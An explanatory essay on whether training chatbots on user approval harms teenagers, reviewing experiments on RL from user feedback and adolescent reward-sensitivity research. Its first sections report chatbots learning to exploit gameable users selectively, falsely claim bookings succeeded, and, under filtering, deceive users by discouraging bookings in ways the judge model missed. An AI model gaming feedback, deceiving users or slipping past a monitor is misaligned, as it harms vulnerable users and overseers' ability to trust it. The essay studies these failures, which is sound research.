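Targeting scores best, but it raises the average by only 0.12, so a company watching overall satisfaction might not notice the change. If the chatbot couldn't tell the two groups apart, encouragement would score higher than honest advice only if more than half of all users were gameable. A small vulnerable group is therefore fairly safe as long as the chatbot cannot recognise its members.

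The chatbot easily learned to recognise gameable users. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the researchers varied the clue that distinguished the two groups. When the groups differed only in their favourite colour, the chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red and give proper advice to people who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible, perhaps because that description at first made it more careful. When the only clue was a subtle difference in what users wrote, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but could do so after two. When even the opening messages were identical, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with non-gameable users.

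None of these tests used age as the clue, but the result for favourite colour suggests that almost any trait could serve as a clue, perhaps even a mention of homework, if it is linked to what people approve of. The experiment cannot show whether teenagers and adults reward different replies, because the researchers decided in advance who would be gameable.

The experiment is also evidence about misreporting, not influence. The simulated users' underlying wishes stayed the same, and the chatbot learned to exploit them. Williams and colleagues therefore call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. They also trained over as many as ten steps of conversation, which should increase the effect of any incentive to influence users. This training was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with training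 on one or two steps.

### Safeguards that worked only partly

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour from public datasets into every round of training. This had little effect in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers gave this model a general instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale, and in a fourth version they used the conversations it rejected as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In therapy talk and political questions, the model removed most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

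With filtering, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to deceive users in another way, by discouraging them from booking. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this, even though the researchers' instructions said that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

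Standard safety tests didn't reveal the problem either. Training on gameable feedback often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. Adding safe examples improved the scores without making therapy conversations much safer. To learn how its chatbot treats teenagers, a company would therefore need to test it on conversations like theirs, because good average results could hide a problem confined to those conversations.

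Another proposal changes the reward. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests a penalty for replies that mirror the user's emotions too closely:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

Here "similarity" compares the emotional tone of the user's message with that of the reply. A similarity of 0.8 would bring a penalty of 0.05 points, and anything up to 0.3 would bring none. The paper presents these numbers as a theoretical baseline. The penalty might discourage a chatbot from echoing a teenager's despair, but it might not apply to a gushing compliment in reply to a miserable message, because the two have different tones.

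### A partial replication with larger and smaller models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used three of the four settings to train 11 models, the largest 28 times the size of the smallest. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model behaved towards gameable users than towards the others.

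Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk but more in action advice and political questions. The correlation between a model's rank by size and its rank by exploitation was −0.84 for therapy talk, 0.81 for action advice and 0.72 for political questions.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Making the chatbot a therapist was enough to break the link between larger size and more harm. The results came close to those for therapy talk only when the researchers also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models apparently respond with more care when told plainly that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a writing style that suggests a person is seeking validation. A teenager who asks a general-purpose chatbot for reassurance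 is closer to the second case, since the chatbot has not been told how easily she is swayed.

Safety training explained why some chatbots did little harm in therapy conversations. Two models of the same size without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots. It was difficult to predict how a model would turn out from its behaviour before training on user feedback. Three models in one family all treated the two groups of users the same at the start, but one ended up more exploitative than smaller models.

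The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message and reinforced the better ones, so a model could learn only from replies it was already fairly likely to write. Williams and colleagues picked the best ten conversations out of 160, which makes it easier for a rare harmful reply to enter the training data. The replication supports the general finding that training can teach a chatbot to exploit some users selectively. But half of its users were gameable, so it doesn't retest the finding that this can happen when only 2% are.

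### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Meta's experiment used real users' reactions instead of simulated ratings. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would earn a heart. Given one reply that had earned a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also closely matched how the rate of hearts had changed when Meta tested each version on users.

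The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Meta assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
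| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The smaller increase is much less certain, with an interval from less than 1% to about 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have sent many.

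Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The scores come from another reward model, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' choices, so they don't measure whether users got worse help. But they show that users and annotators preferred different things once Meta optimized the chatbot strongly enough for hearts.

The replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so training with it could do little to make the chatbot more accurate. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

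People often heart the last message of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Training therefore also made the chatbot say goodbye more often, including in conversations that weren't over. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who were still chatting.

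Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This complicates the claim that training on users' approval simply prolongs use, since a chatbot that asks fewer questions and says goodbye gives people less reason to keep talking. It could still bring people back more often by leaving them in a good mood, but Han and colleagues report the change in hearts, not whether conversations became longer or users returned sooner. The chatbot might never ask Maya a question that would have helped her. She could give its warm farewell a heart before she has explained what happened with her friend.

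### Rewards for returning and staying longer

Other companies have trained on engagement itself. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues at the chatbot company Chai trained a reward model on signs of engagement and used it to choose among possible replies. This lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%. Williams and colleagues note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved Chai and another company known to train on user feedback. They suggest a connection but have no evidence that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour.

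Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes successive versions of the company's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions on users for a week each, and seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the chatbots, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much each user chatted with them.

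These gains came mainly from trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether a user would continue within ten minutes, but decided against using them as direct rewards. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and gave one to the final answer instead, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers above questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery was common, which the researchers connect to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Han and colleagues found much the same bias with hearts. Meta still used the predictions to help select training examples.

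A company can thus make its chatbot considerably more engaging without directly rewarding it for users' reactions. Even if the company excluded teenagers' thumbs-up ratings from training, teenagers could still end up using a chatbot that annotators had helped make more engaging.

Optimizing a chatbot too hard for predicted approval can also fail to increase engagement. One version of Meta's chatbot scored higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons by a reward model built on user conversations, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9% when real people used it. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to raise its reward-model scores in ways that didn't engage users, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

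Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, compared several rewards in one product, a mental health chatbot called Ash. They generated several replies at each turn of a simulated conversation, selected one according to the user behaviour it was likely to produce, and then predicted whether the user would come back:

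- Selecting replies for predicted return visits gave less than half the gain in predicted retention that a mixture of 26 signals achieved. A single reply has too little bearing on what someone does days later.
- Selecting only replies that users were likely to agree with gave 95% of the mixture's gain, but users wrote shorter messages. They also expressed less distress, which the researchers attribute to people disclosing less and not to their feeling better.
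- Selecting for longer user messages increased distress and encouraged people to dwell on their problems.
- Selecting for signs of therapeutic progress, such as new insights, hardly changed predicted retention.

A chatbot trained only to get users to agree with its next reply could raise retention almost as much as one trained on a broad mixture of goals, so a company could get much of the effect without rewarding return visits. In a test with real users, a version trained on a mixture of signals increased long-term retention and also improved the researchers' markers of therapeutic progress. Higher retention therefore needn't harm users, although the markers are signs in a conversation and don't measure mental health.

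A reward for long conversations might favour still other replies, such as romantic ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations, many of them from very heavy users, and reports that after either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long on average. Romance may not have caused this, since people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic. But a reward model trained to predict length would learn the association whatever its cause, and could pass it on to a chatbot.

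### What simulated users and live tests can establish

Simulated users let researchers change one thing at a time and study harm without causing it. They can be used to show that a training method will find a weakness in people's feedback if the weakness exists, but not how many people have it, because the researchers write the weakness into the simulated users' instructions.

Simulated feedback may also reward things that real people don't. Eshuijs and colleagues found that asking the user a question raised a reply's simulated rating in both advice settings. At Meta, training on hearts from real users halved the number of follow-up questions. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because ratings and hearts are different signals, but a researcher who had relied on the simulation would have expected the opposite result at Meta.

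Zhu and colleagues compared their simulator with 16 live experiments. When the simulator and the live experiment both showed a significant change, they agreed on its direction 86% of the time, which supports using the simulator for Ash's users. A simulator of 14-year-olds would need the same check against how real 14-year-olds behave. Some evidence from real people also suggests that the problem is not confined to simulations. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF taught models to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

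Live tests assign users at random, so they can show that the new version caused the change in behaviour. This makes Meta's 28% stronger evidence about hearts than any simulation. But the figure is an average, so it could mean that everyone left 28% more hearts, or that a tenth of users left almost four times as many while the rest didn't change. Live tests also measure only what people do during the test, which often lasts just a week. They don't measure whether people are better off or have begun to want different things.

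None of these experiments compares adolescents with adults, and *CharacterFlywheel* and the study of hearts give no results by age. Meta could show whether training on hearts changes teenagers' reactions more than adults' by reporting the same tests separately for users under 18. Finding out whether the training changes teenagers' preferences would require following them for much longer and measuring something other than hearts.

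## Laboratory and social-media studies of how adolescents respond to reward

For more than twenty years, psychologists have compared how adolescents and adults respond to rewards, at first money and points and more recently likes. Because participants receive the rewards, these studies are direct evidence of how approval affects adolescents but only indirect evidence of how adolescents would give approval to a chatbot, such as by adding a heart to its reply.

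### How researchers measure learning from reward

Many of these studies treat a person as a learner who predicts rewards and corrects the predictions. The prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that error the person uses to correct the next prediction:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward received − old expectation)

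Suppose Maya expects 20 likes for a photo and gets 30, a prediction error of 10. With a learning rate of 0.3, she will expect 23 likes next time, and with a rate of 0.1, she will expect 21. If her next photo gets only 10 likes, her expectation falls to 19.1 in the first case and 19.9 in the second. A high rate makes her expectation follow the latest result closely, which helps when circumstances change quickly but misleads her when results vary by chance. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* calls this formula the most common approach to learning such values and notes that the best rate depends on the environment.

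Researchers cannot observe a learning rate directly, so they record people's choices and search for the rate that makes those choices most probable under the model. They usually also estimate decision noise, which is how inconsistently people choose the option they have learned to value most.

A learning rate is only one measure of reward sensitivity, which is how strongly a reward changes a person's behaviour, mood or brain activity. Different measures can give different results. For example, a teenager could be delighted by every like but hardly change what she does next.

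### A model of when people post

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, adapted a model of animals pressing levers for food to explain when people post on social media. Someone who posts constantly spends a lot of effort, while someone who rarely posts misses likes. The model adjusts the gap between posts to get the best balance. After each post it calculates a prediction error δ:

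δ = R − C/τ − R̄ × τ

R is the number of likes, τ is the time since the previous post, C is the person's sensitivity to the effort of posting, and R̄ is their running estimate of the reward they earn per unit of time. The effort term grows when posts come in quick succession, and the last term grows the longer the person waits, because they could have been earning likes in the meantime.

In an invented example, someone posts after two days and gets 20 likes, with C = 4 and R̄ = 5 per day. The prediction error is 20 − 4/2 − (5 × 2) = 8. If their previous gap was three days, a shorter wait came with a better result than expected, so the model shortens the typical gap. With α = 0.01, it multiplies the gap by e^(0.01 × (−1) × 8), or about 0.92, which would turn 2.5 days into 2.3. It also raises R̄ from 5 to 5.08, so it subtracts slightly more for each day of waiting.

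Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to about 850,000 posts by 2,039 Instagram users. For roughly 70% of them, it explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes had no effect. Users posted again about 18% sooner, or around eight hours, when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On three forums about fashion and gardening, users posted again 8% to 18% sooner when the rate was high.

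Something else, such as being on holiday, could make people both post more and get more likes, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, varying the order. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes. This is good evidence that likes affect posting, but the researchers didn't know the ages of the social-media users and could not compare adolescents with adults.

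### Adolescents and adults on Instagram

da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, used the same model to make that comparison. They analysed 1.7 million Instagram posts from 7,718 adolescents, with estimated ages of 13 to 19, and 8,895 adults, with estimated ages of 30 to 39. The average learning rate was 0.0009 for adolescents and 0.0006 for adults, a difference of 44% before rounding. The rates are tiny partly because the model counts prediction errors in likes, and a typical post received around a hundred or more. The two groups did not differ significantly in the estimated effort of posting, so the result probably doesn't come from teenagers finding the app easier to use.

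The 44% difference corresponds to a standardised effect size of d = 0.08, which means that the two averages are only 0.08 standard deviations apart. If learning rates followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time. Knowing that a user is 15 would therefore barely help to predict how strongly likes affect that user's posting.

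The model also estimates individuals' learning rates poorly. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues simulated users with known learning rates, then tried to recover those rates from the simulated users' posts. The true and recovered rates had a correlation of 0.18, although the method did detect the difference between the two groups' averages. The finding is therefore more credible as evidence about large groups than as a way to identify sensitive teenagers.

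The groups differed in more than age. The adolescents received more likes per post (an average of 208, compared with 97 for the adults) and posted less often (once every 2.2 days, compared with every 1.3 days). Da Silva Pinho and colleagues suggest that adults may also care less about likes because their followers represent less of their social world. The posts date from 2014 and 2015, before Instagram let users hide their like counts.

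In the model, adolescents' higher learning rate means they speed up their posting more when likes exceed their expectations and slow down more when likes fall short, so it can either increase or reduce use. If a chatbot's praise worked the same way, a teenager might come back sooner after a flattering conversation but lose interest faster after a disappointing one.

### When the likes run out

The same researchers tested the effect of a drop in likes on 92 adolescents aged 16 to 20 and 102 adults aged 30 to 40. Participants scrolled through a feed of memes and posted memes they chose from a set that 40 people had already rated. For seven minutes their posts received 28 to 34 likes each, and for the next seven minutes only 6 to 18. Participants rated their mood from 1 to 100 before the experiment, between the two parts and at the end.

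| Average change in mood | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| During the part with many likes | +0.70 | +3.89 |
| During the part with few likes | −5.96 | −2.71 |
| Over the whole experiment | −5.26 | +1.19 |

When likes became scarce, adolescents' mood fell about twice as far as adults' did. The effect was small (r = 0.17), and the p-value of 0.036 was not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The two age groups did not differ significantly when likes were plentiful. Everyone had the many-likes part first, so the larger drop may have occurred because adolescents became bored with the memes sooner than adults did. Lindström and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order.

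Losing likes did not affect adolescents' posting speed more than it affected adults'. A company training an AI can record that a user stopped typing or came back, but it usually cannot see the user's mood. Teenagers could therefore differ from adults in how they feel after approval without the difference appearing in engagement data.

In the third study, researchers looked for brain differences among 96 people aged 18 to 24, who shared their Instagram histories and had a brain scan. On average, they had first posted at 14 and had used the app for almost six years. The researchers used a statistical model to try to predict each person's learning rate from the volumes of 83 brain regions, and noted which regions predicted it better than a random number did. These included the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the putamen, which is involved in processing feedback. The left amygdala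 also helped predict social anxiety and problematic social media use. The analysis was exploratory and had no older comparison group. It cannot show whether brain structure makes people sensitive to likes, whether years of likes affect the brain, or whether something else influences both.

Written comments may resemble chatbot replies more than like counts do. Chen (2025), in *A comparative study of state self-esteem responses to social media feedback loops*, showed 120 adolescents aged 13 to 18 and 120 adults aged 25 to 40 a mock profile with affirming, neutral or critical reactions, including comments. Participants imagined that the profile was theirs, then answered questions about their self-esteem. The kind of feedback affected the adolescents' self-esteem more than the adults'. Chen's test statistic implies that this age difference accounts for about 5% of the variation in self-esteem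 that the other factors leave unexplained, which is modest but larger than the difference on Instagram. However, people may react differently to imagined criticism than to real criticism, and the adolescents may have been better at imagining that the profile was theirs.

Social media may not always be worse for teenagers who respond more strongly to approval. In *Neural Reactivity to Social Reward Moderates the Association Between Social Media Use*, Politte-Corn, Pegg and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical brain activity in adolescents aged 14 to 17 while supposed peers voted on whether to keep them in a game. In text-message surveys over a week, 145 adolescents reported their mood and activities. Those whose brains responded weakly to acceptance reported less positive mood when using social media, but those with stronger responses did not. Their brain responses to winning money made no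 such difference. About a third of the participants were depressed, and the pattern appeared only in girls, so it may not hold for teenagers in general. The study suggests that a person's response to money is a poor guide to their response to peers, and both may be poor guides to their response to a chatbot.

### Does the brain's response to reward peak in adolescence?

Many accounts of adolescence assume that the brain's response to reward peaks in the teenage years, while the systems that restrain it are still developing. Researchers usually measure this response by activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, and especially in a part of it called the nucleus accumbens.

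Following the same people over time gives stronger evidence for a peak in reward response during adolescence than comparing people of different ages once. In the Netherlands, researchers scanned people aged from 8 to their mid-twenties as they won or lost small sums by guessing heads or tails. They scanned most of them again two years later, getting about 240 usable scans each time. The nucleus accumbens responded to winning most strongly in adolescence, and the number of balloons that participants burst in a risk-taking game also peaked then. But their answers to a questionnaire about how eagerly they pursue rewards showed no pattern with age. Individuals' brain responses were not very consistent between the two scans, so the peak describes the average better than it describes any particular teenager.

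Earlier imaging studies had conflicting results on how the brain's response to reward changes with age. van Duijvenvoorde (2015) lists four that found a stronger response in adolescents, two that found a weaker one and three that found little change with age. Some of the conflict may come from the tasks, because several studies did not separate the size of a reward from the risk of not getting it. A brain might respond more strongly to an unexpected win than to a certain reward of the same size.

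Fewer studies have scanned adolescents' responses to likes. According to a review, *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the “Like” Feature on Brain Activity* (2025), receiving a like activates the striatum and several other regions. The best-known experiment with adolescents, by Sherman and colleagues, used an imitation of Instagram and found more activity in the nucleus accumbens when photographs had many likes. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) calls it the most direct imaging evidence on likes but notes that it is a single study. Researchers can't tell from activity in a reward region what a person will do, and many kinds of reward activate the same regions.

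Policy proposals sometimes treat the peak as more precise than the evidence allows. *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development* (Garg, Siriudomsait and Chidiac, 2026) places the peak in reward and social sensitivity at ages 12 to 15 and uses it to suggest different platform designs for different ages. The paper's developmental curves are schematic and do not come from a single dataset. The two Instagram comparisons and Chen's experiment cannot confirm those ages, because each groups together everyone from 13 to 18 or 19.

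### Learning rates change with the task

*Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning* cites a 2019 review by Nussenbaum and Hartley for the conclusion that findings on age and learning rates are mixed. This gives some reason to doubt that adolescents learn faster from reward in general, since their learning rates should then be higher in most experiments.

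Results since then have stayed mixed. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* (2020) compared 25 adolescents with 35 adults and found that the adolescents kept higher learning rates and explored for longer, apparently because they overestimated how much the situation was changing. *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence* (2021), by contrast, found in a larger sample aged 8 to 30 that learning from rewarded outcomes increased into early adulthood. *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence* (2023) found that older participants learned faster from punishment but not from reward. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age and symptoms* (2025) found evidence against a link between age and most of the quantities in its model.

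Different groups of participants could explain some of these conflicts, so Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, three learning tasks in one session:

| What participants had to learn | How reliable the feedback was | Average learning rate after a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
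| Which of two flowers each butterfly preferred | Correct choices won 70% of the time, wrong ones 30% | 0.22 |
| Which of two boxes held gold coins, with occasional unannounced switches | The correct box paid 75% of the time, the other never | 0.77 |
| Which of three buttons went with each picture | Always reliable | 0.07 |

The learning rates for different tasks fell in largely separate ranges. People with relatively high rates in one task did not reliably have them in another, and rates sometimes rose with age in one task but fell in another. This is partly because the best rate differs between tasks. When a box can switch without warning, the latest result is very informative. A person matching pictures to buttons can rely on memory, which the researchers modelled separately.

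A learning rate thus depends partly on the situation. The rate that da Silva Pinho and colleagues estimated describes how likes affected when people posted on Instagram. There is little reason to expect the same difference between adolescents and adults in conversations with a chatbot, so researchers would have to measure it there.

Decision noise was more consistent across tasks. People who made noisier choices in one task tended to make noisier choices in another, and noise changed with age in similar ways, though the agreement was far from complete. *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (2024) also found that choices became less noisy as people grew up.

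If teenagers' reactions to chatbots are noisier too, the main effect would be to weaken the signal a reward model learns from. In an invented example, teenagers and adults both prefer a plain reply to a gushing one, but adults choose it 90% of the time and teenagers only 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on the adults' choices would score the plain reply ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, higher than the gushing one, while a model trained on the teenagers' choices would score it only about 0.85 points higher. Random noise would therefore make teenagers' reactions a poorer guide to what they want, but it would not push training towards flattery unless their errors tended to favour gushing replies.

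### How sensitivity to reward can help

Responding strongly to reward has advantages for someone who still has a lot to learn. *Functional connectivity between the nucleus accumbens and amygdala underlies avoidance learning* (2024) summarises research linking adolescents' pursuit of rewards to exploration and learning as well as risk-taking. A 14-year-old who updates her opinion quickly after a good experience may discover an interest that a more cautious adult would have missed. Sensitivity to peers' approval may also help her find a place in a new group. On this view, a system that gives honest praise for real progress could be especially useful in adolescence.

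Adolescents' circumstances can also change how they respond to reward. In *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (2025), adolescents gave more weight to each piece of feedback after a short period of isolation, especially if the feedback was social. This helped them in the experiment because the rewards kept shifting, which made a high learning rate the best strategy. The researchers warn that in everyday life it could lead people to give too much weight to irrelevant details. A lonely teenager might likewise read more into a chatbot's kind remark, but nobody in the study talked to a chatbot, and a short isolation in an experiment may not resemble months of loneliness.

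### From receiving approval to giving it

These findings could bear on chatbot training in two ways, the more plausible of which involves engagement. Praise from a chatbot resembles a like on social media, and if a teenager responds to it more strongly than an adult would, she may write more or return sooner. A company that trains its chatbot to increase return visits would then be training it to give more praise. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that approval from a chatbot works like approval from people. Participants in the meme experiments responded to likes from strangers, so approval needn't come from a friend to have an effect, but they knew or believed that the strangers were human.

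The other route is through the reactions that teenagers give. Sensitivity to likes is much weaker evidence here, because enjoying likes doesn't in itself make a person give more of them. Some connection is plausible, since Lindström and colleagues cite earlier research in which social-media users gave others more feedback after receiving some themselves. A teenager who feels flattered by a chatbot might heart its message in return. But on social media, people can like a friend's photo to maintain the friendship or in the hope of getting a like back, whereas not hearting a chatbot's messages has no social consequences.

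*Teens are from Mars, Adults are from Venus* (2016), the study that first assembled the Instagram data, provides direct evidence about giving likes. It identified teenagers and adults from their profiles and tags and found that the teenagers gave more likes and wrote more comments. This supports the idea that minors might react more often to a chatbot, but the evidence concerns reactions to other people's posts more than a decade ago.

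### Minors' share of the reactions

A hypothetical example shows how much a difference in reaction rates could matter. Suppose that minors are 10% of a chatbot's users and that each reacts twice as often as an adult. For every 100 users, the ten minors leave 20 reactions in the time that the 90 adults leave 90. Minors then supply 20 of 110 reactions, or about 18%. In general, if minors are a share p of users and react k times as often as adults,

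minors' share of reactions = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

The share grows quickly in conversations where minors are more common. Perhaps they are only 10% of all users but 40% of those who role-play with a particular character:

| How often a minor reacts, compared with an adult | Share if minors are 10% of users | Share if minors are 40% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 5% | 25% |
| Equally often | 10% | 40% |
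| Twice as often | 18% | 57% |
| Four times as often | 31% | 73% |

If a minority of users in the role-play conversations reacted at twice the rate of the others, they would supply most of the reactions. An overall figure of 18% might not show this at all.

If minors heart a chatbot's replies more often than adults do, their extra reactions change the result of training only if they also prefer different replies. If they hearted every kind of reply twice as often but had the same favourites as adults, training would still favour the same replies. Because users heart so few messages, a few enthusiastic teenagers could supply much of the data on an unusual topic.

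A company could check all this from its own records, using the number of replies shown to each age group, the number of reactions each group left, and how many of those reactions remained after filtering. It should compare reactions per thousand replies within the same kinds of conversation, since teenagers might leave more hearts just because they role-play more. It should also count reactions per person to see whether a few heavy users account for the difference.

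Comparing teenagers' and adults' reaction rates would require reliable ages. In the 2016 Instagram study, users' behaviour distinguished teenagers from adults with up to 82% accuracy. If minors were 10% of users and the method were that accurate for both groups, about two-thirds of the people it labelled as minors would be adults. Any real difference in reaction rates would then look much smaller than it was.

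Chatbot records alone couldn't show whether teenagers and adults react differently to the same reply, because a chatbot writes different replies to different people. An experiment could show both groups the same conversations, with either a flattering or a plain reply, and let them leave a heart. If the flattering replies got more hearts from teenagers than from adults, that would be evidence that teenagers are more likely to reward flattery, which studies of likes haven't established. Measuring how the same participants respond to receiving likes would also show whether the people most sensitive to approval give it most readily.

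## Panel studies and experiments on how far adolescents' preferences change

When a company trains a chatbot on Maya's heart reaction at 14, it treats that reaction as evidence of what she wants. How long the evidence stays accurate depends on the kind of preference. A passing taste, such as liking a particular joke, may last a week. Patience and willingness to take risks, which economists call economic preferences, affect many kinds of decision and usually change more slowly. Moral and political values are views about what is right, and identity is a person's sense of who they are and which groups they belong to. Researchers have followed political attitudes for decades, mostly in adults, while many experiments on adolescents have focused on patience and risk-taking.

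### How long attitudes last

A panel study puts the same questions to the same people several times, often years apart. Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, used American election panels from 1956 to 1980 to test two hypotheses about when attitudes settle. Under the "impressionable years" hypothesis, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then their openness drops sharply and stays low. Under the other, people grow gradually more resistant to change throughout life. The results supported the impressionable years hypothesis. However, the respondents were of voting age, so the study leaves out most of adolescence.

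Young adults might change more because more happens to them, or because they give new information more weight. *Opening "Openness to Change"* used the Watergate scandal, to which people of all ages were exposed, to separate these explanations. The results again supported the impressionable years hypothesis. If young people give new information more weight, the same conversation with a chatbot could change a younger user's views more than an older user's.

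Much of the change that panels record in adults doesn't last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 survey measures of attitudes and behaviour from American adults who answered three times over four years. Suppose someone rates their agreement with a statement at 3 the first time and 5 the second. If they have changed their mind, the best guess for their third answer is 5. If they have a settled view and their answers vary around it, the best guess is the average, 4. Kiley and Vaisey estimated which pattern fitted each question better:

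third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

When φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers predict the third equally well, as they would if people had settled views. As φ approaches 1, the second answer becomes a better predictor than the first, a sign of lasting change. β reflects how consistently people answer, and α is a constant.

Most of the observed change was short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults. It was also more common in behaviour that others can see, such as church attendance and party membership, than in private attitudes such as political ideology. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that groups and institutions help people keep up a change. Conversations with a chatbot are private, which gives some reason to expect their effects on values or identity to fade unless friends or family reinforce them.

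Adults' values change too. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans who were about 28 on average at the start. The importance they gave to openness to change correlated at 0.54 to 0.67 with their answers three and a half years later. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place in the ranking. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* found that values kept shifting until about age 50. A correlation of 0.55 among teenagers therefore wouldn't show that their values were unusually unsettled.

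Some adolescents already have steady political preferences. In *The development of stable party preferences* (2015), a Belgian panel study, adolescents who supported the same party as their parents were far more likely to keep supporting it than those who formed their first preference independently. The opinions a teenager forms without her parents may therefore be among the easiest to change, although agreement at home could also sustain a preference she has hardly thought about.

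### How far another person's opinion moves a teenager

Experiments can show what caused a change, which panels cannot, but they usually cover minutes instead of years. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015) asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum to rate the risk of everyday acts, such as cycling without a helmet, from 0 to 10. After each rating, visitors usually saw another one that supposedly came from a group of teenagers or adults, but that a computer had generated at random. They then rated the act again.

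All age groups moved towards the ratings they saw. The last column applies each group's average shift to someone who first gives a rating of 4 and then sees an 8:

| Age | Share of the gap that people moved | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 33% | 5.3 |
| 12–14 | 27% | 5.1 |
| 15–18 | 18% | 4.7 |
| 19–25 | 12% | 4.5 |
| 26–59 | 7% | 4.3 |

Susceptibility fell steadily from childhood, with no peak in the teenage years. Only the 12- to 14-year-olds were influenced more by teenagers than by adults. A chatbot that writes like a teenager might therefore have more influence at this age than one that writes like a teacher, though the experiment didn't test this. The second rating came seconds after the first, so the shift may not have lasted. A risk rating is also partly a belief about the world, and it can be sensible to revise a belief after learning that others disagree.

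Knoll, Leung and colleagues (2017) found in *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* that the direction of the influence also matters. In *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence*, Ciranka and van den Bos (2025) had 166 people aged 10 to 26 choose repeatedly between a certain 5 points and a gamble for more. In half of the choices, participants first saw what somebody else had chosen. Seeing a risky choice made people of all ages more likely to gamble, by similar amounts, while seeing a safe choice affected younger participants more. The study found no peak in social influence during adolescence, although the researchers had predicted that adolescents would be more open to it than both children and adults.

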